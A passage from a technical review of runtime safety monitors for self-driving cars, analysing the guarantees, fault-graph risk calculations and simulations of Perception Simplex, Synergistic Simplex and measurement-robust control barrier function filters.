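| 1.5 m | 41.5 m | 24.8 m/s |
| 3.67 m | 100 m | 38.6 m/s |

A person or an object lying on the road may be lower than 0.75 m, and the guarantee does not cover obstacles that low at 17.7 m/s. With the denser beams of the Waymo LiDAR, the exact minimum height stays below half a metre out to 75 m, and the formula would then allow about 33 m/s for the same sedan.

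The assumed delay *L* looks too low. In the group's measurements, the geometric detector took up to 38 milliseconds and the rest of the monitor up to 10, so the worst case is nearly five times *L*. The 0.1 m margin is also smaller than the distance error allowed in the test on recorded traffic, which was more than a metre at this range. Correcting either value lowers the limit by less than 0.5 m/s, but the wait between scans can lower it more. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations for their 2026 paper, the LiDAR produced only two scans per second. If an obstacle comes within the guaranteed distance just after a scan, the next scan is half a second later, and adding this wait to *L* lowers the limit to 14.4 m/s.

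### Evidence from recorded traffic

To test the detector on real data, Bansal and colleagues randomly chose 16 clear-weather scenes from a set of 202 that Waymo had published. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. The researchers removed those too close for the roof LiDAR to detect and those the car could not hit before stopping, which left 7,565 that posed a collision risk.

In an automatic comparison, the detector located 7,402 of these within the tolerances. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a missed obstacle. In 153 cases, they judged that the label was larger than the real object or out of place. In the remaining ten, the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes, and they counted it as found.

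This result agrees with the theorem, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent successes would be, because the labels repeat from one frame to the next. All ten split cases, for example, were the same vehicle in consecutive frames. The people who had analysed the detector also decided every doubtful case in its favour. All the scenes had clear weather, so the test gives little evidence of how often the condition on LiDAR echoes fails in ordinary driving.

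### Simulations below and above the limit

The researchers simulated a car driven by the Apollo software, with a stationary vehicle in its path. The car started at one of eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and one of ten distances from 10 to 100 m. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for 800 runs per setup, and planned 2,400 runs over three setups for the revised study. They discarded the 0.3% of runs in which the car became unstable at 35 or 40 m/s and left the road.

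Two of the setups test the guarantee. In one, the Apollo software crashed at the start and the monitor braked at once, which is the best that braking can achieve. In the other, the researchers injected a fault that made the monitor treat the vehicle as missed, so the monitor braked as soon as the geometric detector found the vehicle. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the worst outcome for each combination was the same in both setups.

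The car still crashed in some tests. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop, so if it starts 10 m from the obstacle, no monitor can prevent the collision. The guarantee covers obstacles that the car approaches from beyond its stopping distance, but not those that suddenly appear closer. The tests cannot confirm the exact limit because the closest starting speeds on either side of it were 15 and 20 m/s.

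The car still stopped safely in some runs above the limit. The detector sometimes found the vehicle earlier than the model guarantees, and false detections sometimes made the car brake early. When the car started far away, Apollo itself slowed the car. Apollo's planner was therefore working in these runs, so they do not show what happens when the planner fails too.

The 2026 simulations resembled a real missed detection more closely. Bansal and colleagues recorded a neural driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, so the car drove as if nothing were there. The car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with Perception Simplex.

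### When the planner ignores a detected obstacle

Step 3 of the procedure limits the guarantee. If the neural detector reports an obstacle, the monitor leaves it to the planner, even if the planner does nothing about it. There are four cases for a stationary obstacle on the car's planned path when the car is below the speed limit.

| | Planner works | Planner ignores obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
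| Neural detector reports the obstacle | Planner avoids it | Nobody brakes |
| Neural detector misses the obstacle | Monitor brakes | Monitor brakes |

A car whose planner ignores obstacles is safer when its neural detector also fails. The emergency brake then overrides the planner's commands, so the planner fault makes no difference in the bottom row. The bottom right cell, where both fail, follows from how the monitor works, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover it. Bansal and colleagues use a graph of how faults spread between components and claim the guarantee only for runs in which obstacle detection is the sole fault.

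Bansal and colleagues illustrate the top right cell with a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the neural detector misses the deer, the monitor brakes, which may prevent the collision or at least soften it. Braking also gives the detector more time to detect the deer. Once the detector does, the monitor withdraws its override, even if the car then hits the deer.

If the planner is faulty, a late detection can therefore lead to a collision that the monitor would have prevented. Suppose the car is travelling at 17 m/s when the monitor starts braking, 21 m from a missed obstacle. Half a second later the neural detector finds the obstacle, and the monitor returns control. The car is now travelling at 13.25 m/s with 13.4 m left, and it needs 11.7 m to stop, so the planner has to resume braking within about 0.13 seconds. A working planner might manage this, but if the planner ignores the obstacle,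 the car will hit it.

The designers restrict the monitor on purpose, arguing that overrides should be confined to the types of fault the safety layer can handle. That layer can detect obstacles and brake, but it cannot compare paths. Hitting a deer may be the best choice if the alternative is a worse collision with other vehicles, but the monitor cannot determine when that is the case.

The restriction also lets the car pass stopped vehicles. A monitor that braked for every obstacle within the stopping distance would cover many planner faults, but it would also stop the car behind a parked vehicle that the planner was about to pass. In the simulations, Apollo had to pass a stationary vehicle, and with the narrow monitor it still could. The group hopes to add verified planning functions later so that the safety layer can handle more types of fault.

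### When the car leaves its planned path

Step 4 depends on how the monitor predicts the car's motion, and the group has done this in different ways. In *Risk Ranked Recall*, Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021) considered every position that the car and the object could reach before the car could stop, with either accelerating in any direction at up to 7.5 m/s². *Synergistic Redundancy* adopted this test, which is very cautious. A car at 17.7 m/s takes 2.4 seconds to stop, and by then its possible positions fill a circle about 21 m in radius, which extends well beyond the road.

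In the revised version, the monitor assumes that the car follows its planned path. This avoids braking for objects far to the side, but it seems to open a gap. This is an inference from the design, not a result the group reports. Suppose the neural detector misses a lorry parked beside the lane. The planned path runs past the lorry, so the monitor detects no collision risk and does not brake. If a steering fault then pulls the car off its path, the car may hit the lorry. The monitor may detect the danger once the planner updates the path, but by then the car may not have room to stop.

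The version in the 2026 simulations treats the detector's whole field of view as critical, which would largely close this gap. But when the missed obstacle stood in the next lane, the car completed its route in only one of ten runs with this monitor, compared with all ten without a monitor. In an earlier test of the revised version, an obstacle in the next lane hardly affected the car's speed, although that test did not inject a fault into the neural detector.

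### Fog, moving obstacles and failed hardware

Fog shortens the LiDAR's range. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues take the range to be a tenth of its clear-air value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. For the simulated car, these ranges are 10 m and 1 m, and the speed formula gives limits of 12.1 m/s and 3.6 m/s. The monitor can enforce these limits only if something measures the visibility correctly, which the designers leave to other work. If the fog is too thick, the monitor directs the car to a safe stopping place, but the unverified driving software has to take it there, so a planner fault can defeat this fallback. Separately, ice reduces the car's deceleration, and at 3 m/s² the limit drops to 11.2 m/s.

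The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still. It extends to a car moving away, because such a car never comes closer than the point where the detector found it. It does not cover oncoming or crossing traffic, which Bansal and colleagues call an open problem. A car braking from 17.7 m/s needs 2.4 seconds to stop, and in that time an oncoming car at 10 m/s covers about 24 m, more than the distance at which detection was certain.

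The guarantee does not cover failed brakes or a failed LiDAR. The neural driver in the 2026 simulations used LiDAR as well as cameras, so a fault in a shared LiDAR can again cause both detectors to fail. If both miss the same obstacle, the monitor finds no disagreement and does not brake.

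## Synergistic Simplex: a map of covered and uncovered fault regions

Perception Simplex often brakes for obstacles that are not in the car's way, because its geometric detector measures where an obstacle is but not which lane it is in. The driving software already has a neural lane detector that could supply this information. In May 2026, Bansal and colleagues proposed Synergistic Simplex, in which the safety layer uses the lane detector's output.

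Designers normally keep learned outputs out of the safety layer, because a fault in the network could otherwise disable the monitor too. According to Bansal and colleagues, the safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit using learned outputs there. They prove that, under certain conditions, Synergistic Simplex can use them and still keep the guarantee of Perception Simplex. The proof is correct, but the guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection fails at the same time, Synergistic Simplex can be much riskier than Perception Simplex.

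### Three zones

The new safety layer finds missed obstacles as before, but it responds to them differently. It uses the lane boundaries to place the obstacle in one of three zones:

- If the obstacle is in the car's own lane, the monitor applies the emergency brake, as before.
- If it is in an adjacent lane, the monitor only releases the throttle.
- If it is further to the side, the monitor does nothing.

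A lane fault can therefore disable the emergency brake. Suppose a 1.9 m wide car is travelling at 16 m/s in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane. A motorcycle stands 20 m ahead, between 0.8 m and 1.6 m to the right of the lane's centre, so the car will hit it unless it brakes. The neural detector misses the motorcycle, but the geometric detector finds it. Perception Simplex brakes at 7.5 m/s², and the car stops after about 17 m.

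In Synergistic Simplex, the outcome depends on the lane detector. If it mistakes a tar seam for the right-hand lane line, it may put the line 1 m too far to the left. The motorcycle then appears to be in the next lane, so the monitor only releases the throttle. If the car slows at 0.5 m/s² while coasting, it hits the motorcycle at 15.4 m/s.

### The fault graph

Bansal and colleagues analyse such cases with a graph of how faults spread through the software. Each node is a function, and an arrow from one function to another means that the second depends on the first and may inherit its faults. The main nodes are

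- an upstream stage, which prepares sensor data for the obstacle detector,
- the neural obstacle detector,
- the geometric detector in the safety layer,
- the lane detector,
- the planner, which is downstream of the others and produces the command that the car executes.

In any given run, each function is either healthy or faulty. A fault passes along an arrow with a certain probability. The earlier analysis of Perception Simplex was a special case in which faults always pass. For the lane detector, three probabilities matter:

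- *f*₁ is the probability that a lane fault makes the planner's output faulty.
- *f*₂ is the probability that a fault in the neural obstacle detector does so if no monitor intervenes.
- *f*₃ is the probability that a lane fault makes the safety layer's detector faulty.

Perception Simplex has no arrow from the lane detector to the safety layer, so *f*₃ appears only in the new design. In the motorcycle example, the misplaced lane line is a fault that passes along this arrow.

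The model assumes that the graph contains no loops and that every path ends at the planner. For Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues also assume that the safety layer's detector never fails within its stated conditions. They drop this assumption for the new design because a lane fault can now propagate to the detector. Their calculation still requires the weaker assumption that the detector has no faults of its own.

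The graph does not represent the size of a fault. A lane line that is 10 cm off and one that is 1 m off may both count as lane faults, although only the larger error hides the motorcycle from the emergency brake. So *f*₃ is an average over all lane faults, and it depends on how often large ones occur.

### When both detectors fail

Suppose the lane detector and the neural obstacle detector are both faulty. Without a monitor, the planner's output stays correct only if neither fault reaches it, which has probability (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂). The probability of failure is therefore

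1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂

Perception Simplex blocks the obstacle fault because its own detector is working and the monitor applies the brakes. Only the lane fault can still reach the planner, so the probability of failure is *f*₁.

In Synergistic Simplex, the obstacle fault gets through if the lane fault has also corrupted the safety layer. The obstacle fault then has probability *f*₂*f*₃ of causing a failure, in place of *f*₂, and the total is

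1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂*f*₃) = *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

In an invented example with *f*₁ = 0.3, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.8, the probability of failure is 0.93 without a monitor, 0.30 with Perception Simplex and 0.804 with Synergistic Simplex. Out of 1,000 such joint faults, Perception Simplex prevents 630 failures and Synergistic Simplex prevents 126.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design's risk always lies between those of the other two designs, and they call it "marginally higher" than that of Perception Simplex. In the example it is 2.7 times as high. The difference in risk between these two designs is *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁), which is small only if at least one of the three factors is small. With *f*₃ = 0.05, for instance, the new design's risk would be 0.33. The new design loses a share *f*₃ of the protection that Perception Simplex gives against this joint fault. The paper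 does not support the word "marginally", because it does not estimate any of the three probabilities.

The phrase is easier to defend if it refers to the risk per trip, since most trips have no joint fault. If both detectors failed together once in a million trips, the example values would add about one faulty command in two million trips. That increase might be acceptable in exchange for less braking, but this depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which the paper does not measure either.

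The formulas also assume that faults pass along different arrows independently. But the same misplaced lane line might both make the car steer wrongly and mislead the safety layer. Depending on how strongly these two effects are correlated, the new design's risk in the example could range from 0.72 to 1. Even the lowest value is more than double the 0.30 of Perception Simplex.

### Three fault regions

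Bansal and colleagues show the guarantee envelope as two overlapping circles, one for obstacle-detection faults and one for lane-detection faults. The circles form three regions, and the table gives the probability of failure in each, using the same example values.

| Region | Faulty component | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Obstacle detector only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
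| 2 | Both detectors | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.804 |
| 3 | Lane detector only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both designs guarantee safety only in region 1. In region 3, the lane fault reaches the planner directly, and neither monitor checks for it. The fault may also corrupt the new safety layer, but that does no harm in this region because the neural detector has not missed anything.

The paper treats regions 2 and 3 as equivalent because both lie outside the envelope. It also states that a lane fault "does not introduce new failure modes" compared with Perception Simplex. The formula for region 2 contradicts that statement. Its term *f*₂*f*₃ describes the safety layer failing to brake for a missed obstacle because the lane data are wrong, which cannot happen in Perception Simplex.

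Both designs have the same envelope, even though their risks in region 2 differ greatly. A guarantee of this kind covers a region only if the probability of failure there is zero. Once that probability is above zero, it can rise from 0.30 to 0.804, or from 0.001 to 0.72, without changing the theorem.

### Which outputs the safety layer may use

Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use only independent functions, meaning those with no path in the graph to or from the neural obstacle detector. This excludes upstream functions, which have a path to the detector, and downstream functions, which have a path from it.

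Synergistic Simplex counts lane detection as independent because the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not use each other's output. It proves that the safety layer can use the lane detector's output without losing any guarantee that Perception Simplex gave. Perception Simplex guarantees safety when the obstacle detector is faulty and the lane detector is healthy. In that case the lane detector has no fault to pass on, so the safety layer still works and the probability of failure is still zero. When the lane detector is faulty, Perception Simplex already gave no guarantee.

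An upstream function is different because Perception Simplex already covers its faults. Suppose an upstream stage filters out LiDAR echoes from raindrops before the neural detector receives the scan. If the stage also removes the echoes from a real obstacle and the neural detector misses that obstacle, two components are faulty. The geometric detector works on the unfiltered scan, so the monitor still brakes.

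If the geometric detector used the filtered scan instead, it could miss the same obstacle. Suppose a fault passes from the upstream stage to the geometric detector with probability 0.8, and from the neural detector to the planner with probability 0.9. When both the upstream stage and the neural detector are faulty, the probability of failure would rise from zero to 0.72. The safety layer would no longer cover this joint fault, so the theorem rules out this connection.

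Bansal and colleagues also exclude downstream functions that depend on the neural detector's output, such as a module that refines the list of detected obstacles. Feeding their results back into the safety layer would create a loop that the paper's model cannot handle. The paper leaves this case to future work.

The 2024 design in *Perception simplex* seems to contain such a connection. Its monitor uses the planned path to decide whether the car could hit a missed obstacle, and the planner depends on the neural detector. The graph in the 2026 paper has no arrow from the planner to the safety layer, so the paper's analysis fits the 2024 design less well than it fits the version that treats the whole field of view as critical.

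### Checking the planner's commands

Synergistic Simplex also has a link from the safety layer to the driving software, so that the planner can go around an obstacle instead of stopping. It works in four steps:

1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The safety layer checks the command against a set of constraints, such as the positions of obstacles. If the command passes, the car executes it.
3. If the command fails, the safety layer sends the constraints to the planner and requests a new command.
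4. If the new command passes the check, the car executes it. If not, the safety layer applies its own fallback, such as braking.

A separate theorem states that the executed command always satisfies the constraints. It mainly assumes that the check is sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe command, and that a safe fallback always exists. The proof covers the three possible sources of the executed command. The original command and the recomputed one reach the car only after passing the check, and the fallback is safe by assumption.

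The theorem assumes nothing about the planner, so it covers any planner fault, as the original Simplex does. If the check relies on the geometric detector, the theorem also covers a planner fault combined with a missed obstacle. The graph does not cover this joint fault of perception and planning, because in its formulas the planner's output is faulty only if it inherits a fault from another function.

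The theorem's scope depends on which obstacles the constraints include. If they included only those the neural detector missed, as in Perception Simplex, the planner could still drive into an obstacle the detector had reported. To cover this fault, the safety layer has to check each command against every obstacle the geometric detector finds.

The proof also applies to only a single moment. For the guarantee to hold over a whole trip, each approved command must leave the car in a state from which the fallback still works. The original Simplex tests for this at every check. The 2026 paper assumes this condition for the fallback but does not state it for the planner's commands, so designers would have to add it to the constraints. They would also have to allow for replanning time. At 16 m/s, a planner that needs 0.2 seconds to compute a new command uses up 3.2 m of the stopping distance.

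A lane fault can make the check unsound. This is an inference from the two links, which Bansal and colleagues do not analyse together. Suppose the neural detector reports the motorcycle from the earlier example, but a faulty planner ignores it and commands the car to drive on. If the check covers only obstacles in the car's own lane, and the misplaced lane line puts the motorcycle in the next lane, the safety layer approves the command. The theorem does not apply in this case because one of its assumptions is false.

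The table combines the assumptions of the two theorems. The right-hand column applies when the check uses the geometric detector and includes every obstacle the detector finds.

| Faulty components | Theorem from the fault graph | Theorem on checked commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle detector | Covered | Covered |
| Planner | Not covered | Covered |
| Obstacle detector and planner | Not covered | Covered |
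| Lane detector, alone or with others | Not covered | Covered only if the check does not use lane data |

Using lane data lets the car pass obstacles in the next lane, but the check then no longer covers lane faults. A check without lane data would cover more joint faults, but would also cause the unnecessary braking that Synergistic Simplex was meant to reduce.

### The simulations

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA simulator. The driver was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera images and LiDAR scans into driving commands. They compared the driver alone, the driver with Perception Simplex and the driver with the lane link added. In one scenario a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane, and in the other it stood in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own. They ran each combination ten times, for 60 runs in total, in clear daylight without other traffic.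 To simulate the missed detection, they replayed commands from an empty road.

| | Driver alone | Perception Simplex | With lane link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision rate, obstacle in the car's lane | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collision rate, obstacle in a neighbouring lane | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

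When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped in time under both monitors. It completed none of these routes because each run ended once emergency braking stopped the car.

With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the lane link raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. If the two monitors were equally good, a gap this large would appear in only about 2% of such tests. In the unfinished runs, the lane data showed the obstacle protruding slightly into the car's lane, so the monitor braked. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either monitor. The driver alone took 10.5 seconds but exceeded the safe speed.

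The runs are good evidence that the lane link reduces unnecessary braking, but weaker evidence of safety. All ten used replayed commands, no traffic and the same weather, so they are closer to one test repeated than to ten different situations. The researchers also assumed that lane detection was correct, so every run with a fault belonged to region 1. They could have tested region 2 by shifting the lane lines by various distances while the neural detector missed the obstacle. The resulting collisions would have given a rough estimate of *f*₃.

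TransFuser++ cannot take constraints from a safety layer, so the researchers tested the link to the planner in a different simulator, nuPlan. The missed obstacle was in the car's lane, and the safety layer passed its position to the planner. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%). It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car got so close to the obstacle that the monitor had to brake.

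This result is hard to compare with the zero completions in CARLA because the planner and the simulator were both different. It shows that the link can help a planner that responds early enough. The injected fault was again a missed obstacle, so the result does not test the theorem's main strength, protection against a faulty planner. No run combined the two links.

### Lane detection compared with brakes

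Bansal and colleagues defend their reliance on lane detection by comparing it to the assumption of working brakes in Simplex proofs. They argue that a car also needs correct lane detection to drive safely, since if it misjudged its lane, it could drift into oncoming traffic whether or not the safety layer used the lane data. They conclude that the new design relies only on what safe driving already required.

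Synergistic Simplex correctly notes that the guarantee of Perception Simplex also excludes lane faults. But in Perception Simplex, lane faults don't affect the safety layer, and the emergency brake still works during one. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer needs correct lane data to decide whether to brake. The trusted base therefore now includes a neural network, although the architecture was meant to avoid trusting neural networks.

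The comparison fits TransFuser++ particularly badly. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes its design. An encoder turns the sensor data into an internal description of the scene, which separate parts of the network use to mark lanes, draw boxes around vehicles, and choose a path and speed. Marking lanes is an auxiliary task that helps train the encoder, and the part that chooses the path and speed does not take the lane output as an input. That part also receives points in the centre of the lane from a map, about 30 m apart on average.

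Lane marking and driving can therefore fail separately. Jaeger and colleagues show TransFuser, an earlier version of the network, steering into the opposing lane at night while its picture of the road was quite accurate. It should also be possible for the network to mark lanes wrongly and still drive correctly. A fault that affects only the part that marks lanes does not reach the planner, so *f*₁ is zero. By the formulas above, the probability of failure in region 2 would then be zero with Perception Simplex and 0.72 with Synergistic Simplex. Synergistic Simplex therefore lacks protection that Perception Simplex had against this kind of lane fault.

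The shared encoder also makes joint faults more likely. In the graph, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent because neither feeds the other, but a fault in the encoder can corrupt both. That fault can also reach the safety layer through the lane detector, although the theorem prohibits a direct connection from an upstream function. The theorem still holds because it applies only while the lane detector is healthy. But if one cause often produces both faults, multiplying their separate rates underestimates how often the car enters region 2.

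Shared encoders are common beyond TransFuser++. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the dominance of lightweight multi-output designs to tight limits on time and computing power. For example, *AurigaNet* (Ghasemzadeh, 2026) presents a single network that detects objects, lanes and the drivable area. Giving lane detection its own network would remove this common cause, but the car would need more computing power.

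Even separate networks would share sensors and weather. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six object-detection networks and four that map lane dividers, road edges and crossings, all using cameras and LiDAR. Both groups did much worse when camera frames and LiDAR beams were missing together. In simulated snow, the mapping networks' average precision fell from 62–75 to 19–24. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a calibration fault can shift positions while every sensor still appears healthy. Such a shift between camera and LiDAR could put a correctly detected obstacle in the wrong lane. Bansal and colleagues exclude sensor failures by assumption.

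They also describe lane detection as comparatively mature, but it has done less well in road tests. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLKA*, recorded more than 7,000 km of driving with the lane-keeping systems of production cars. The systems had trouble with markings that were faint or contrasted poorly with the road surface. At merges, exits and intersections, they often left the lane or switched off. A driverless car with better sensors and a map may do better than these driver-assistance systems. Some of the cars also left their lanes because the steering was too weak for sharp bends, which is not a perception fault.

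There is less research on bad weather. *SnowyLane* (2025) notes that robust lane detection has received less attention than robust object detection, and that common public datasets contain hardly any snow-covered roads. A developer who wants to estimate how often lane detection fails in snow would first have to collect suitable data.

Brakes are easier to trust because engineers can state what they must do, such as deliver a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² within a given time, and test whether they do it. A similar requirement for the lane detector could limit the error in the position of the lane lines to, say, 1 m. The safety layer could then allow for that error by braking for any missed obstacle within 1 m of the estimated lane. In the motorcycle example, the car would stop, and the guarantee would extend to every lane error of up to 1 m. But the car would also brake for missed obstacles up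 to 1 m outside its lane, which would bring back some of the unnecessary stops. Someone would also have to show that the lane detector's errors stay within 1 m, including on worn markings and in snow.

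## A safety filter that tolerates bounded measurement error

If the lane detector's error had a known limit, the safety layer of Synergistic Simplex could allow for it. Control engineers have a general method for this, based on control barrier functions. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed these functions partly for cars, but a filter built on them needs the vehicle's exact state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the method to measurements whose error stays within a known bound. Their theorem covers a faulty planner and a perception error at the same time, provided the error is small enough.

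### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* gives every state *x* of the vehicle a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For the vehicle that must stay at least 5 m from a wall, *x* is the distance to the wall in meters and *h*(*x*) = *x* − 5.

The monitor limits how fast *h* may fall:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, so *h* can fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the limit but cannot fall at all when it is at the limit. With *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*, a vehicle that starts 4 m from the limit is still at least 1.4 m away two seconds later, and it never crosses the limit.

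Let the command *u* be the speed at which the vehicle approaches the wall, and suppose the vehicle reaches that speed instantly. Then *h* falls at the rate *u*, and the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.5(*x* − 5). The vehicle may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 9 m from the wall, up to 0.5 m/s at 6 m, and not at all at 5 m.

A safety filter takes the planner's command and finds the closest command that meets the condition. In this example it picks the smaller of the planner's speed and 0.5(*x* − 5), so if the planner commands 3 m/s at 9 m, the vehicle drives at 2 m/s. With several controls, such as steering and braking, finding the closest command is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Where a Simplex monitor would switch to its backup controller, the filter only adjusts the planner's command.

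### Allowing for the error

In general, the rate of change of *h* is *r*(*x*) + *s*(*x*)*u*, where *r* is the change that happens without any command and *s* is the effect of each unit of command. The filter has only an estimate *x̂* of the state, which may be wrong by up to *ε*. Dean and colleagues therefore require

*r*(*x̂*) + *s*(*x̂*)*u* − *ε*(*K*ᵣ + *K*ₐ + *K*ₛ|*u*|) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x̂*))

The three constants state how much *r*, *α*(*h*) and *s* can change, at most, when the state changes by one unit. Each one pays for a different consequence of the error:

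- *εK*ᵣ allows for a wrong prediction of how *h* changes on its own.
- *εK*ₐ allows for a wrong value of *h*. If the estimate is too optimistic, *α*(*h*) permits too fast a fall.
- *εK*ₛ|*u*| allows for a wrong prediction of what the command does. It grows with the command, so a strong manoeuvre needs more margin than a gentle one.

Replacing the estimate with the true state can reduce the safety margin by at most the sum of these terms, which the filter has already subtracted. The original condition therefore holds at the true state, even though the true state is unknown.

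For the wall, *r* is zero and *s* is −1 everywhere, so *K*ᵣ and *K*ₛ are zero. The function *α*(*h*) = 0.5(*x* − 5) changes by 0.5 per metre, so *K*ₐ = 0.5. With an error bound of 2 m, the condition is

−*u* − 2 × 0.5 ≥ −0.5(*x̂* − 5)

which simplifies to *u* ≤ 0.5(*x̂* − 7). This is the 7 m rule from the first wall example, except that the vehicle now slows down gradually instead of stopping at once.

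### The envelope is a strip

The guarantee envelope is a vertical strip when plotted with the size of the perception error on the horizontal axis and the planner fault on the vertical axis. It includes every planner command if the error is at most 2 m, and none if the error is larger. The table compares the strip with the overestimates at which the vehicle actually stays 5 m from the wall.

| Planner | Errors the theorem covers | Overestimates that are in fact safe |
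| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at a measured 10 m | Up to 2 m | Up to 5 m |
| Stops at a measured 8 m | Up to 2 m | Up to 3 m |
| Never stops | Up to 2 m | Up to 2 m |
| Speeds up towards the wall | Up to 2 m | Up to 2 m |

The middle column is the same in every row because the theorem makes no assumptions about the planner. The last two rows show that proving a wider strip for this filter would require such an assumption.

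This guarantee allows perception and planning to fail together, whereas the theorem of Perception Simplex applies only when obstacle detection is the sole fault. The Simplex and RSS proofs have the same structure, but their strips have zero width because they take the measured state as exact. Here the strip's width limits how close the vehicle can get on every trip, to 7 m with an accurate sensor and 9 m with one that reads 2 m too low.

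### What the theorem assumes

Designers must know how the vehicle responds to commands. Suppose the ground slopes towards the wall, so that the vehicle moves 0.2 m/s faster than commanded. It stops only when the filter commands 0.2 m/s backwards, at a measured distance of 6.6 m. That is safe if the sensor is accurate, but if the sensor reads 2 m too high, the vehicle is only 4.6 m from the wall. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar weakness in filters that predict the vehicle's path under a backup controller. Wrong model parameters make these predictions inaccurate, so the paper's filter tightens its conditions by a certified bound on the prediction error.

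The error bound must also hold at every state in the safe set, including rare ones, but Dean and colleagues point out that machine learning research tends to study average errors. They model the error at a state as a constant plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from nearby states, so halving that term takes four times as many examples. From this they calculate how many examples each part of the safe set needs. But the result behind this model, which applies to a simple method that averages nearby examples, holds only with high probability and only at one state at a time. They call extending it to a whole region nontrivial.

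They also assume that each measurement could come from only one state. A pedestrian hidden behind a van breaks this assumption, because the camera image is the same whether or not the pedestrian is there.

Finally, the filter's optimisation problem must have a solution. If the vehicle can carry out commands of any size, a solution exists when *ε* is smaller than at least one of |*s*|/*K*ₛ and (*r* + *α*(*h*))/(*K*ᵣ + *K*ₐ), both evaluated at the estimate. In the first case the command's effect outweighs the uncertainty about it, and in the second the system is safe without any command.

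In *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) give an example in which both fail. The estimate is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At the estimate the command has no effect on *h*, so a larger command only increases the margin to subtract, and the problem has no solution. Yet the command *u* = 2 satisfies the original condition at every possible state. Near 1.05 the system drifts towards danger and the command helps, while near 0.95 the command does harm but the system has enough slack to tolerate this. The measurement-robust condition combines the worst drift with the worst effect of the command, although no single state has both. Tan and colleagues' filter considers drift and the command's effect together for each state, so it can find commands like this one.

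Actuator limits can also leave the problem without a solution, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Suppose the vehicle is 6 m from the wall and the sensor's error suddenly changes from 2 m too high to 2 m too low. The sensor now reads 4 m, so the rule requires the vehicle to reverse at 1.5 m/s. If the vehicle has no reverse gear, no available command satisfies the rule, even though standing still would be safe.

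### What slack does to the guarantee

To handle cases where no command satisfies the filter's condition, engineers often add a slack variable *δ*, the amount by which the filter may break that condition. The filter then minimises ½(*u* − *u*ₚ)² + *Pδ*², where *u*ₚ is the planner's command and *P* is a large penalty. This problem always has a solution. In the case without a reverse gear, the vehicle stands still. But Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed filter does not necessarily enforce safety.

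Slack weakens the guarantee in the wall example. Because the penalty is squared, a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective, so the filter uses some slack whenever it intervenes, even if a command without slack exists. Solving the minimisation gives a stopping point at a measured distance of 7 − *u*ₚ/*P* metres. With *P* = 100 and a planner that keeps commanding 2 m/s, this is 6.98 m, so a 2 m overestimate leaves the vehicle 2 cm too close to the wall. If the planner keeps commanding 20 m/s, the vehicle stops 20 cm too close.

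The result now depends on the planner's command, a dependence the original theorem rules out. In this example, designers could repair the guarantee by capping the command before it reaches the filter. With a cap of 5 m/s, an extra margin of 5 cm would be enough. Where the condition can be satisfied only with slack, the violation may be large, so no such simple repair exists.

### Why a missed obstacle is outside the strip

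As with RSS, the filter has no condition to enforce for an obstacle that perception never reports, which is a different kind of fault from a small error in *x̂*.

A margin for distance error cannot replace the second detector of Perception Simplex. If "nothing in sight" is treated as a distance of 100 m, the range of the sensor, then missing a wall 5 m away is an error of 95 m. To cover misses at any distance, the rule would have to be *u* ≤ 0.5(*x̂* − 100), and the vehicle could not move even on an empty road.

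### The Segway simulation

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe set limited how far and how fast the Segway could tilt. In the first test, the measured tilt was always 0.2 too low. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the robust filter, which was configured to tolerate errors of up to 0.2.

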